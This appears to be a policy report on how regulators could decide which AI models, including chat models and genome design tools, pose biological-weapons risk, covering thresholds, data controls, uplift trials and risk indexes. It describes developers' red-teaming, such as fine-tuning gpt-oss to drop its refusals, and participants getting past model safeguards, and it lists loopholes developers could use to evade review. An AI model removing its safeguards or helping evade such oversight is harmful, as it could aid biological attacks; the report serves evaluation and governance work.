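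The order also gave no unit for measuring the share, which a developer could exploit. Suppose it trains a model on 10 trillion letters of DNA, with each letter as one token, and 4 trillion tokens of English, at about four characters per token. DNA is then 71 per cent of the tokens but only 38 per cent of the characters, so the developer could honestly call the model biological or not, depending on the unit. It could also add ordinary text until DNA was a minority by any measure. For a model the size of Model 4, that would roughly double the compute, a significant but hardly prohibitive increase.

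A developer could also avoid the threshold by taking someone else's text model and training it further on biological data. Over the model's whole training, the data might still be overwhelmingly text. The order did not specify whether the share of biological data applied to all of a model's training or only to the latest round. A better rule would set an absolute amount of biological data, so that adding text would not help a developer avoid it.

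The order is no longer in force, and a later one, Executive Order 14409, focuses mainly on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

### Sensitive data as the trigger

In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, a group led from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, proposed a narrower rule in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science*. They would require an independent evaluation before release for models trained with very large compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. They would also require one for models trained with less compute on especially sensitive biological data that are not widely accessible.

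No specialised biological model meets the compute condition yet, since Evo 2 would have needed about 45 times as much compute. The rule does not require most of the training data to be biological, so a developer could not avoid it by adding text. It targets very large general models that are also trained on a great deal of biological data. The rule does not define "very large quantities", so a regulator would have to set a number.

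Whether the rule covers tools like Model 4 depends entirely on the sensitive-data condition. The developer would declare which restricted datasets it had used, and whoever controlled access to them could confirm this from their records. This is a better check than the US order offered, because the information would come from someone other than the developer. But it works only while access is controlled. Once the owner of a sensitive dataset publishes it, the data are widely accessible, and the condition, read literally, would no longer cover models trained on them. A developer that owned its data could publish them first and then release the model without an evaluation, which would be the worst outcome for safety.

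Bloomfield and colleagues deliberately kept the rule narrow because they did not expect the models of 2024 to pose substantial risk and worried that a broad rule would hamper ordinary research. A federal agency would run the evaluations with help from the government's AI safety institute, starting from a presumption in favour of openness. The agency would have limited power to change the definition as the technology developed. The rule would apply regardless of who paid for the research.

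They also recognise that a declaration made at release soon goes out of date. Within weeks of the publication of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, other scientists had fine-tuned it on a type of data that its developers had deliberately left out. The data were benign, but the original developers' declaration, though accurate, would have given an authority no information about the modified model.

### Classifying the data before anyone trains on them

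One answer is to control hazardous data before they reach any developer. More than 100 researchers endorsed such controls at a 2025 meeting marking 50 years since the Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a detailed scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels for newly created data about disease-causing organisms.

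The lowest level would contain the vast majority of biological data and have no restrictions. The second would require managed access, and the third would require users to prove their identity and credentials. At the top two levels, researchers would need approval and would work in a secure computing environment, where they could run code on the data but not take the data away. The operators of these environments should also stop researchers from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, which would prevent developers from publishing those models.

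The scientist in charge would classify the data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. A new Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics would write the rules and examine the most concerning experiments. Scientists could appeal against a decision to an independent body. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues want the rules to cover everyone, including privately funded laboratories, and want the reviewers to be independent of the agencies that fund the research.

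This makes the declaration much easier to check than a developer's account of its training mix. The committee can compare the scientist's classification with the planned experiment, and the secure environment can log who used the data. But the scientist makes the first classification and has good reason to choose a low level, since a high one brings delays and makes the data harder to share.

Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues criticise existing American policy for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", a question that two careful people can answer differently. Yet their own definitions of the four restricted levels use the same phrase to describe what an AI system might learn from the data. They would have the Board replace it with specific lists of data types and quantities. That would leave less room for argument, but a laboratory could avoid a limit on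 quantity by splitting one dataset into several smaller ones, each below the limit. The exemption for data on a serious continuing outbreak has good public health reasons, but it could tempt people to describe other work as outbreak research.

The scheme also assumes that a model's abilities closely follow what its data describe. Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they will have to redraw the levels if models learn to generalise well from large amounts of ordinary sequence data. Where the assumption holds, they expect data controls to make open release safer, because people who downloaded a model would find it harder to get the data needed to make it dangerous. They want every country with significant biological laboratories to adopt similar rules, because a dataset published in one country is available in all of them.

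The rules would not apply to existing data. If the developer of Model 4 had trained it entirely on genomes that were already public, the developer would have nothing to declare.

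## How tests for dangerous capabilities work and why their results are disputed

Compute, size, breadth and training data are indirect evidence of whether a model is dangerous. The alternative is to test the dangerous ability itself. This testing is most developed for general language models, mainly in biology and cybersecurity, and developers' published reports show that a single result depends on many judgements.

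### From a threat to a release decision

Testers start with a threat scenario, such as an amateur trying to make a known virus. They work out which of the model's abilities would help that person most, and set a threshold for how much help is too much. Since they cannot ask anyone to make a weapon, they choose safer tasks that require the same ability. They then try to get the model's best performance on those tasks, a step called elicitation, and score the results. Finally, somebody uses the score to decide whether to release the model.

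Companies differ in the first step of testing, which is choosing a threat scenario. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's scenario, in which a novice creates a known biological threat. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has two scenarios, one in which people with low or moderate skill make medium-impact weapons and one in which highly skilled people make high-impact weapons. Anthropic separates help with existing weapons (CB-1) from help with new ones (CB-2).

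The threshold is usually a description rather than a number. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift". Uplift is how much better people do with the model than with whatever else they could use, and there is no agreed amount that counts as meaningful. One way to choose an amount is to estimate the harm that would follow from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Someone would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justified the added risk.

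Choosing the tasks also requires judgement. OpenAI used four sets of questions, covering failed experiments, mistakes in laboratory procedures, practical know-how that experts rarely write down, and planning an attack. Most of the questions are harmless, so testers have to infer from a high score that a model good at ordinary laboratory problems would be equally good at dangerous ones.

Elicitation can greatly change a test result. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of long-answer questions because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, partly to stop it refusing, it did better than human experts. The second result matters more for an open model, since anyone can do the same training. Smaller choices also affect scores, and Meta's model did better on written biology questions without its usual standing instructions.

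Testers also need something to compare a score with. They often use the scores of human experts, which depend on the conditions the experts worked under. In one study, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI or ask colleagues. An expert with a whole day might have done much better.

OpenAI also considered other evidence, such as the available safeguards, in its release decision. Wallace and colleagues say only that their results contributed to that decision.

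### Three ways of testing

Testers can ask the model questions, have experts probe it, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much the model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who do not.

| Method | Cost and duration | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmark (a fixed set of questions) | About $0.4 million to $2.9 million to create, then easy to repeat on new models | A low score is good evidence that the model cannot help much. A high score does not show that a person could use the help. |
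| Expert red-teaming (specialists try to get dangerous help and judge its quality) | Many hours of scarce experts' time | Whether the model's advice contains serious mistakes, in the opinion of a few people |
| Uplift trial on a computer | Up to 13 hours per task, and two months for one group in a recent study | How much the model improves people's answers |
| Uplift trial in a laboratory | $1.9 million and eight weeks, after long preparation | How much the model improves practical work, for the people and tasks in the trial |

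The costs in the table come from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. By its figures, a laboratory trial can cost less than a benchmark, but people who can run a trial are hard to find. The trial in the table took four people more than a year, though METR expects later ones to go faster.

Until 2025, benchmarks were enough to clear a model, because models did worse than experts on them. That year, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in the virologists' own specialities. OpenAI still classed o3 below its "High" level for biology, so in its view even this result did not show that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

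Red-teaming by experts can find flaws that a benchmark misses, such as a plan that would fail at its third step, but the panels are small. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom judged the model's help with chemical weapons.

### What the uplift trials found

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, RAND, 2024) reports an early trial in which 36 people planned a biological attack, some with only the internet and others also with one of two language models. Plans made with one model scored slightly worse than those made with the internet alone, and plans made with the other scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so the study is a poor guide to open models, whose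 users can remove the refusals.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect. They tested biology novices on eight sets of computer-based questions and problems. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did written tasks, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47 with scientific backgrounds and programming experience usually did one longer task each, under one of the two conditions.

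Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. About 90 per cent said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them, so more skilled users might have gained more. But some participants had experience testing language models, which a typical amateur would not have. A few also found test questions from two of the benchmarks online.

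Laboratory work is harder to learn from a screen. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial so far of whether AI models help novices do it. They randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one that gene therapists use to carry DNA into cells.

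Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69 per cent of them kept human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. That last difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, though the true figure could be between 0.74 and 2.62.

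Part of the reason was that models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and participants could not always tell. Both groups said YouTube was more useful than any single model, probably because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching somebody do it. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less.

The trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but the actual rates were far lower. Even if the models had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent. That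 is more than three times as many as took part.

METR considers the result informative anyway. Biologists and professional forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 and 27 per cent, and several people lowered their risk estimates after seeing the result. But the models were from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. They also gave participants a working laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up.

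Experts may be a greater concern than novices. They can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so they might get dangerous help from a model that a novice could not use. Anthropic ran two biology uplift trials for its Claude Mythos Preview model, one on virology procedures and one on a catastrophic scenario. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, though even their best plans were not fully workable. METR expects trials with expert teams to be much harder to run in a laboratory, because experts are harder to recruit and success at making something new is difficult to define.

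### OpenAI's worst-case test of an open model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a process Wallace and colleagues call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a model of this quality from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used its own best training methods.

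The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to almost zero, and it performed as well as before on general tests. For biology, the team then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions, and gave it specialist data that included laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to find. They also had several copies of the model answer each question and took the most common answer. This did not further improve its scores on the two biology tests they tried, although using extra compute this way can help a great deal in mathematics.

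The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every biology test but one, where it scored one point higher. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally did slightly better than the best open models of the time. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would add little to the risk from existing open models.

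In the comparison, OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its rivals, and it did not give the open models the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what the rivals could do at their worst. With equal treatment, gpt-oss's lead would probably have been smaller, which strengthens the case that its release added little risk. But the scores also understate, by an unknown amount, how dangerous the open models already in circulation were.

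Meta did no malicious fine-tuning of its Code World Model, an open programming model with 32 billion parameters. It assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models, whereas OpenAI had assumed almost the opposite. Meta published the weights because the model did no better than three existing open models on tests of dangerous abilities, and it plans to explore such fine-tuning in future assessments.

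One of those three models was gpt-oss, which OpenAI had released partly because it was only slightly ahead of other open models. Its release then raised the level that later models had to exceed. Tse and colleagues warned that small increases in risk can add up in this way. A fixed threshold would prevent this, but OpenAI and Meta each compared their model with whatever was already available.

Wallace and colleagues also found evidence that general ability predicts ability in biology. OpenAI had removed about half of several biology datasets from the early training of gpt-oss, but had not done so for o4-mini, one of its closed models. The two models did about equally well on general tests. If biology data mattered a great deal, o4-mini should have been better at biology, but gpt-oss did about as well.

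This comparison supports using general ability as a proxy for danger, at least for language models. It also weakens the case for judging such models by the amount of biology data in their training. But it covers only two models from one company, and halving some datasets is very different from removing the hazardous material completely.

### When nobody can rule the danger out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had. Anthropic's *System card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that the company had not shown that the model would give serious help with biological weapons but could not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's uplift trials had found a notable improvement in people's plans for acquiring such weapons.

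A developer has good reasons to act on this kind of uncertainty. Benchmark results can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities in the strongest models, and a laboratory trial takes longer than the few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR counted four new leading models during the eight weeks of the trial it worked on. Being too cautious also does relatively little harm with a hosted model, because the company can relax its filters later.

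METR suggests running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still reliable, and releasing models on benchmark evidence between trials. It says this works only for releases that a company can at least partly reverse, so open weights would need a trial before release.

The judgements are also getting harder. Anthropic decided in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, and called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also said that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Openly releasing such a model would amount to releasing it without safeguards.

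Given the results of Hong and colleagues, whether the models in their trial could be released would depend on who had the burden of proof. If a law let an authority stop a release only by showing that the model gave serious help, the authority would have to allow every model in the trial. If the law instead required the developer to rule out serious help, the developer could not do so, because the same results are consistent with the models more than doubling people's success.

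If developers had to rule out danger, any model that beat experts on biology benchmarks would need a large trial to clear it, and most would not have one. The law would then restrict nearly all strong general models, much as a compute threshold does but at far greater cost. It would also favour large companies, since few universities could spend $1.9 million on testing one model.

In the invented cases, the requirement would correctly hold back the chat models, Models 1 and 2, whatever their compute. Model 3 would pass easily because a speech transcriber cannot answer questions about viruses. If the authority had to prove danger, it might fail to stop Models 1 and 2, because even a trial as large as the one by Hong and colleagues could miss the effect. Neither version covers Model 4, since a genome design tool cannot take these tests.

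Anthropic has moved away from yes-or-no thresholds. According to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card, the safety policy the company adopted in February 2026 gives more weight to an overall assessment of risk. This suits a company that can adjust its safeguards month by month, but an authority deciding whether a developer may publish a model's weights still has to answer yes or no.

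### Two American definitions

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is one of two American texts from that year that define the models they cover partly by what those models can do. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), applies to "covered frontier models" but gives no number or list of abilities to define them. It tells several agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities, and has the director of the National Security Agency decide how capable a model must be to be covered.

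The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to do this. Because the test is classified, a developer cannot tell from the order whether its model is covered. It has to ask the government, under a voluntary scheme that can also give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using this part to require a licence to publish a model. It does not mention biology, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the assessments may build on voluntary tests that a federal AI centre already runs, which cover biological and chemical weapons as well as hacking.

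The other text is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Congress has not passed it. The bill would pause work on any system trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had written rules (Stan 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison sentences of up to 20 years.

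The bill also covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. It defines a "precursor" trait as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine. The bill lists six such traits and would make a system with any one of them illegal. The table shows two of them with the other definitions.

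| Definition | Does a test exist? |
|---|---|
| Executive order: cyber capability above a level set by the National Security Agency's director | The order required one by August 2026, but it is classified |
| Bill, pause: trained with 10^25 operations or more | Yes, by counting compute |
| Bill, precursor: can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | Researchers can measure the speed-up, but nobody has agreed how much is "greatly" |
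| Bill, precursor: can get round restrictions to hack into computers | Hacking benchmarks exist, but without an agreed pass mark |
| Bill, superintelligence: better than humans in most domains or tasks | Breadth tests exist, but they disagree about which abilities to count |
| Bill, superintelligence: could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | No, and nobody could safely run one directly |

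Only the compute threshold gives a clear result, and Model 1 is the only invented model it would cover. Reason points out that the sponsors said today's models can automate research to build smarter AI and hack into computers. By that description, the leading models already have two of the banned traits.

Current models may also be close to meeting the superintelligence definition. The best models already score above the top level of ADeLe, one of the breadth tests. One could argue that they already outperform people in most domains, or point to the jobs they still cannot do. Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* sets a lower bar, which is matching human performance across a broad range of domains. It also includes any system that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. This addition is sensible for open weights, but testers would have to do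 something like OpenAI's fine-tuning to apply it.

According to Reason, the ban on precursor traits would apply to anyone who possesses such a system, as well as its developer. If an open-weight model had one of the six traits, everyone who had downloaded it could be breaking the law, even if no one had tested it.

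## Judging the hazard of biological design tools

The tests for chat models require a model that can read a question and write an answer, so they don't work on genome design tools. A genome design tool takes a string of DNA letters and returns another string, or a score for how plausible a sequence is, and the user then has to find out in a laboratory whether the result works. Most attempts to judge these tools therefore look at a tool's description instead of its performance.

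### Why tests for chat models do not transfer

Testers can only give Model 4, the hypothetical genome design tool, the kind of task it performs, such as predicting a mutation's effect, and check its answers against existing laboratory measurements. This works for properties that scientists measure routinely, but there are few measurements to check against for the most worrying ones, such as how easily a virus spreads between people. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that biological models could not yet predict these properties accurately, largely for lack of suitable data.

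Expert red-teaming suits chatbots better than biological design tools. Halstead notes that the policymakers who recommended it were worried about chatbots, and meant trying to get a chatbot to give unacceptable advice. An expert can read such advice and spot the step that would fail, but cannot read a new genome thousands of letters long and tell whether it would produce a working virus. Most design tools also have no refusals for a red team to bypass. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes that the alignment techniques used on general-purpose models transfer poorly to biological ones.

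Tests of design tools can use safe stand-ins, as Hong and colleagues did in their uplift trial with a gene-therapy virus. One team, whose work the same review describes, used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses were viable. This is good evidence that these tools can help design a simple virus. But Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, so a test on bacteriophages probably overstates what the published version could do with human viruses.

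A more direct test would mean making the dangerous thing. In another case from the review, researchers used a model built for drug discovery to generate tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules within hours. Finding out how many were toxic would have required making and testing them. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* describes laboratory accidents as a persistent source of biological harm, frequent but usually of lower consequence. A law that required laboratory proof for every suspicious tool would add to the work that risks such accidents, possibly in places with little safety capacity. It would also produce a list of dangerous designs known to work, which may be a greater hazard than the untested tool.

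Some testing is possible without a laboratory. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (October 2025) wrote that there was "no comparable evaluation framework" for biological models to match the tests for language models. They proposed BioRiskEval, which measures how well a model captures patterns in viral sequences, predicts the effects of mutations, and predicts virulence, meaning how severe an infection is. They found that withholding data from training did not reliably keep these abilities out of a model. They caution that their results do not directly show a real-world threat, because the model's predictions remained modest. BioRiskEval is probably the closest available test of domain hazard for a tool like Model 4, but nobody has agreed on the score at which a release should be stopped.

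### The Global Risk Index

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation from RAND Europe, explains how the researchers built it:

1. They defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, genome design, pathogen property prediction and automated experiments.
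2. They searched for tools in every category and found 1,131. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives 1,107.)
3. They picked 57 state-of-the-art tools to assess individually.
4. They rated each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities, and on how mature and available it was.
5. They combined the ratings into a composite score.

The score puts each tool into one of three groups. Thirteen tools were red, meaning the researchers recommended action. Another 15 were amber, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes as needing case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. The published Index does not name the tools, but *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that protein engineering had more tools needing immediate action than any other category.

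Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open source, and 47 of the 57 tools had at least one open component. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* adds that the analysis found no correlation between a tool's misuse-relevant capabilities and how accessible it was. Developers therefore do not seem to have restricted the more dangerous tools more often than the rest, though a sample this small could hide a weak tendency. Some developers do limit access. Google DeepMind, for example, gives AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, only to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

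The Index is a reasonable way to decide which tools deserve a closer look, and Zakaria presents that as one of its purposes. It is harder to use for release decisions because availability is part of the score. Suppose an index averaged three ratings from 1 to 5. Before release, a hazardous new tool might get 5 for capability, 2 for maturity and 1 for availability, which averages 2.7. Once the developer published the weights, its availability rating would rise to 5 and its average to 4.0. The score would reach its highest level only after the authority could no longer prevent the release. An authority using such a score would have to rate every tool as if it were already public.

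Zakaria gives no figure for how often two assessors would put the same tool in the same group. Zhou and colleagues checked this for their breadth scales. A similar check would be fairly easy here, since two teams could score the same ten tools separately. Until someone does this, a developer whose tool is rated red can't know whether a different team would have rated it amber.

### NTI's four risk levels

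Under the Nuclear Threat Initiative's framework, by Carter and Butchello, the developer judges how far its own tool could help bring about a list of misuse scenarios for that kind of tool, adapted from the Index. The resulting risk level, from 1 to 4, determines who may have the tool.

| Risk level | Example in the framework | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
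| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or small molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, with no experimental validation | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that can evade existing immunity | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
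| 4, high | Trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

A tool can move up a level if its developer trained or validated it on new experimental data instead of public data, if it produces working designs that are very different from anything in nature, or if it works across a wide range of organisms. The last factor measures generality within biology, but it carries less weight in the examples than data and validation. The most general model in the table is at level 2, while the level 4 example could be quite narrow.

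Laboratory validation can raise a model's level under the framework even if the model itself has not changed. A general genome model that nobody has validated is at level 2, but Carter and Butchello say that experimental validation of novel designs may warrant a higher level. Evo 2 resembles the level 2 example, but scientists have since made working bacteriophages from designs by the Evo models. The framework's wording could therefore justify a higher level for Evo 2, even though its weights are the same and anyone can already download them. This also gives a developer who wants a low level some reason to skip the experiments, which are the best evidence of what the tool can do.

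Carter and Butchello present the levels as a starting point for developers who cannot get a full expert assessment. Like Zakaria, they report no check on whether two people would choose the same level. The scenarios leave a lot of room for disagreement, since the developer has to decide what counts as a "significant" potential for harm. Carter and Butchello add that well-resourced developers' assessments of their own tools have been ad hoc and specific to each tool.

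### Reading the published evidence

An authority could also judge a tool from what scientists have published about it. This costs little and needs no cooperation from the developer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* offers a useful scale for sorting the evidence, because it separates achievements that people tend to run together:

- predicting a structure or function
- improving an existing sequence
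- designing a working protein
- generating a gene
- generating a sequence as long as a genome
- constructing a viable organism
- generating an organism with hazardous properties

The Evo models have reached the next-to-last step, for viruses that infect bacteria. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory, though the review describes the barriers as getting lower. It also stresses that a sequence can be new without being dangerous. A high-consequence pathogen would probably need several further traits, such as spreading easily and evading immunity, and writing unusual sequences is not evidence that a model can supply any of them. A design close to a known sequence can also be dangerous if the known sequence is harmful.

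Assessments of the risk from biological tools have reached quite different conclusions. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), whose contributors include staff at Cohere, found that existing studies were often speculative or had immature methods, and that current biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. Less than a year later, the Global Risk Index put nearly a quarter of its leading tools in the red group. The conclusions differ partly because the two assessments addressed different questions. A tool can have capabilities that would help a weapons programme without posing an immediate risk, if nobody who would misuse it has the necessary laboratory skills.

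When a developer asks to release a new model, usually the only paper about it is the developer's own, which tends to cover what the tool does well for medicine or basic science. Published evidence of hazard comes later, if at all, from other scientists who have the weights.

### Whether a score predicts harm

Someone who wants to cause harm has to do many things besides design, including getting materials, making the agent and keeping it stable. A design tool helps with one step, and how much that help matters depends on the others.

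Suppose a project has five steps and the attackers have a 30 per cent chance of succeeding at each. Their overall chance is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. A tool that raises their chance at the design step to 90 per cent raises the overall chance to 0.73 per cent, three times as high. If their chance at the design step had instead been 1 per cent, the same tool would raise the overall chance from 0.008 per cent to 0.73 per cent, 90 times as high. A test of the tool would give the same score in both cases, because they differ only in how hard design was without it.

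Sceptics can argue that the hard steps are mostly in the laboratory, so a better design tool changes little. Hong and colleagues' results fit this view, since few of their novices could finish the practical work with or without AI. There is more reason to worry about people who already have a laboratory and skilled staff, because design may be what limits them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately for different kinds of user, partly because even a modest improvement could matter a lot to a well-equipped group. None of the methods for rating design tools does this yet. The Index gives each tool a single composite score, and NTI's framework gives it a single level.

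The laboratory steps may also be getting easier. In tests described in the same review, a liquid-handling robot running scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, that AI agents could carry out the initial steps of using biological tools, which could lower the expertise a user needs. A score that assumed an expert user would therefore become outdated as agents improved.

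In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026), Turner, a data scientist who has worked in and around biodefence for about 15 years, introduces a preprint on how far these measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A low score can still help to clear a tool, as it can for a chat model. But few design tools have been tested this way, even on a computer, so most of the available ratings are based on descriptions of the tools, which cannot rule out a capability.

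### The cost to science

Researchers have good reasons to publish their tools. Carter and Butchello, who interviewed developers and funders of biological tools and databases, accept that reproducing results, peer review and further development often require access to the full code, data and weights. Users can adapt a hosted model only if the host lets them train it further.

The tools that a hazard criterion would restrict most tightly are also among the most useful in an epidemic. Carter and Butchello give the example of a tool that predicts how deadly or transmissible an emerging virus is. It could guide vaccine designers, but it could also help somebody design a more dangerous variant. Wrongly judging such a tool hazardous could delay work on a vaccine, and restricting it does some harm even when the judgment is right.

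Checks on whether users are legitimate tend to favour people at well-known, well-funded institutions and to disadvantage newer organisations, particularly in the Global South, so several of the interviewees wanted flexible criteria. Many of them thought a simple registration, with a confirmed email address and an affiliation, would reduce risk without much burden on users. The burden is greater for the people who run the tool, because a university group with little money and high staff turnover may not be able to keep checking applicants for years after the student who built the model has left.

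Companies can manage access to their models more easily than universities can. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through its servers and gives the weights only to academic and other non-commercial users. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can widen access, since many biologists lack the computing power or programming skill to run a downloaded model. But servers cost money, so Carter and Butchello ask funders to offer free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Without that money, restricting a university's model could mean that hardly anyone uses it.

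The framework's own cut-off is broad enough to restrict a general protein or genome model even though the model's rating is "low". If Evo 2's developers had followed the framework, they could have offered the model to everyone through a server but not as a download. An authority that restricted only the Index's red tools would have held back 13 of the 57, and one that also restricted the amber tools would have held back 28.

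### What researchers have built in 2026

RAND published a risk-scoring tool in February, and *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of which biological requests models refuse, cites it alongside the Index. RAND's larger project, the Risk Index Observatory, would turn the Index from a one-time survey into a continuous one. RAND plans automated web searches to find new tools soon after they appear. A language model would screen the tools' technical descriptions, and experts would review the tools it selected. The public would see summaries on a website, while trusted government users would get more detailed assessments.

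This should help with the Index's age, which is a serious weakness. Zakaria reports that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a list of the leading tools probably goes out of date about as fast. But automated screening, like reading the literature, depends on what developers write, so a language model could overlook a capable tool with a bland description as easily as a person could.

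RAND is also developing a calculator that would let developers enter a model's characteristics and their plans for releasing it, and get back a risk estimate with suggested voluntary safeguards. RAND says it will do this "without functioning as a safety certificate". That limit is sensible because nobody checks the developer's answers, so the result is mainly useful to developers who want an accurate estimate. If a law accepted the result as permission to publish, developers would soon learn which answers produced a low score.

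Other work this year looks at tools and agents together. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) benchmarks how well language models use protein design tools, and Lee and colleagues recommend targeted tests of what agents can design. This work fills part of the gap, because an agent with a tool may be able to do things that neither can do alone. Testing them together also makes a tool harder to rate, because an authority would have to decide which agent to test it with.

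### Rating Model 4

Suppose the developer of Model 4 wants to publish the model's weights. The developer trained it on a wide range of genomes and has done no laboratory work with its designs. Suppose also that the model can seriously help someone cause biological harm, but nobody at the authority knows this yet.

Model 4's rating under the Global Risk Index depends on whether the assessors recognise that ability from the developer's paper. If they do, and they rate the model as though it were already public, the rating will probably be red and the authority will stop the release. If they rate it in its current state, unvalidated and unavailable, the rating could easily be amber or lower.

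Model 4 looks most like the level 2 example on NTI's scale. Level 2 rules out open release, which is the right decision, but the reason has little to do with the hazard. The framework would put the same restrictions on a harmless genome model that was equally broad and equally unvalidated. Level 2 is also too lenient for a dangerous model, since anyone with a legitimate affiliation could download the weights and post a copy. If the developer had trained Model 4 on high-risk pathogens and confirmed its predictions in a laboratory, the model would be at level 4, where each user must show a specific project.

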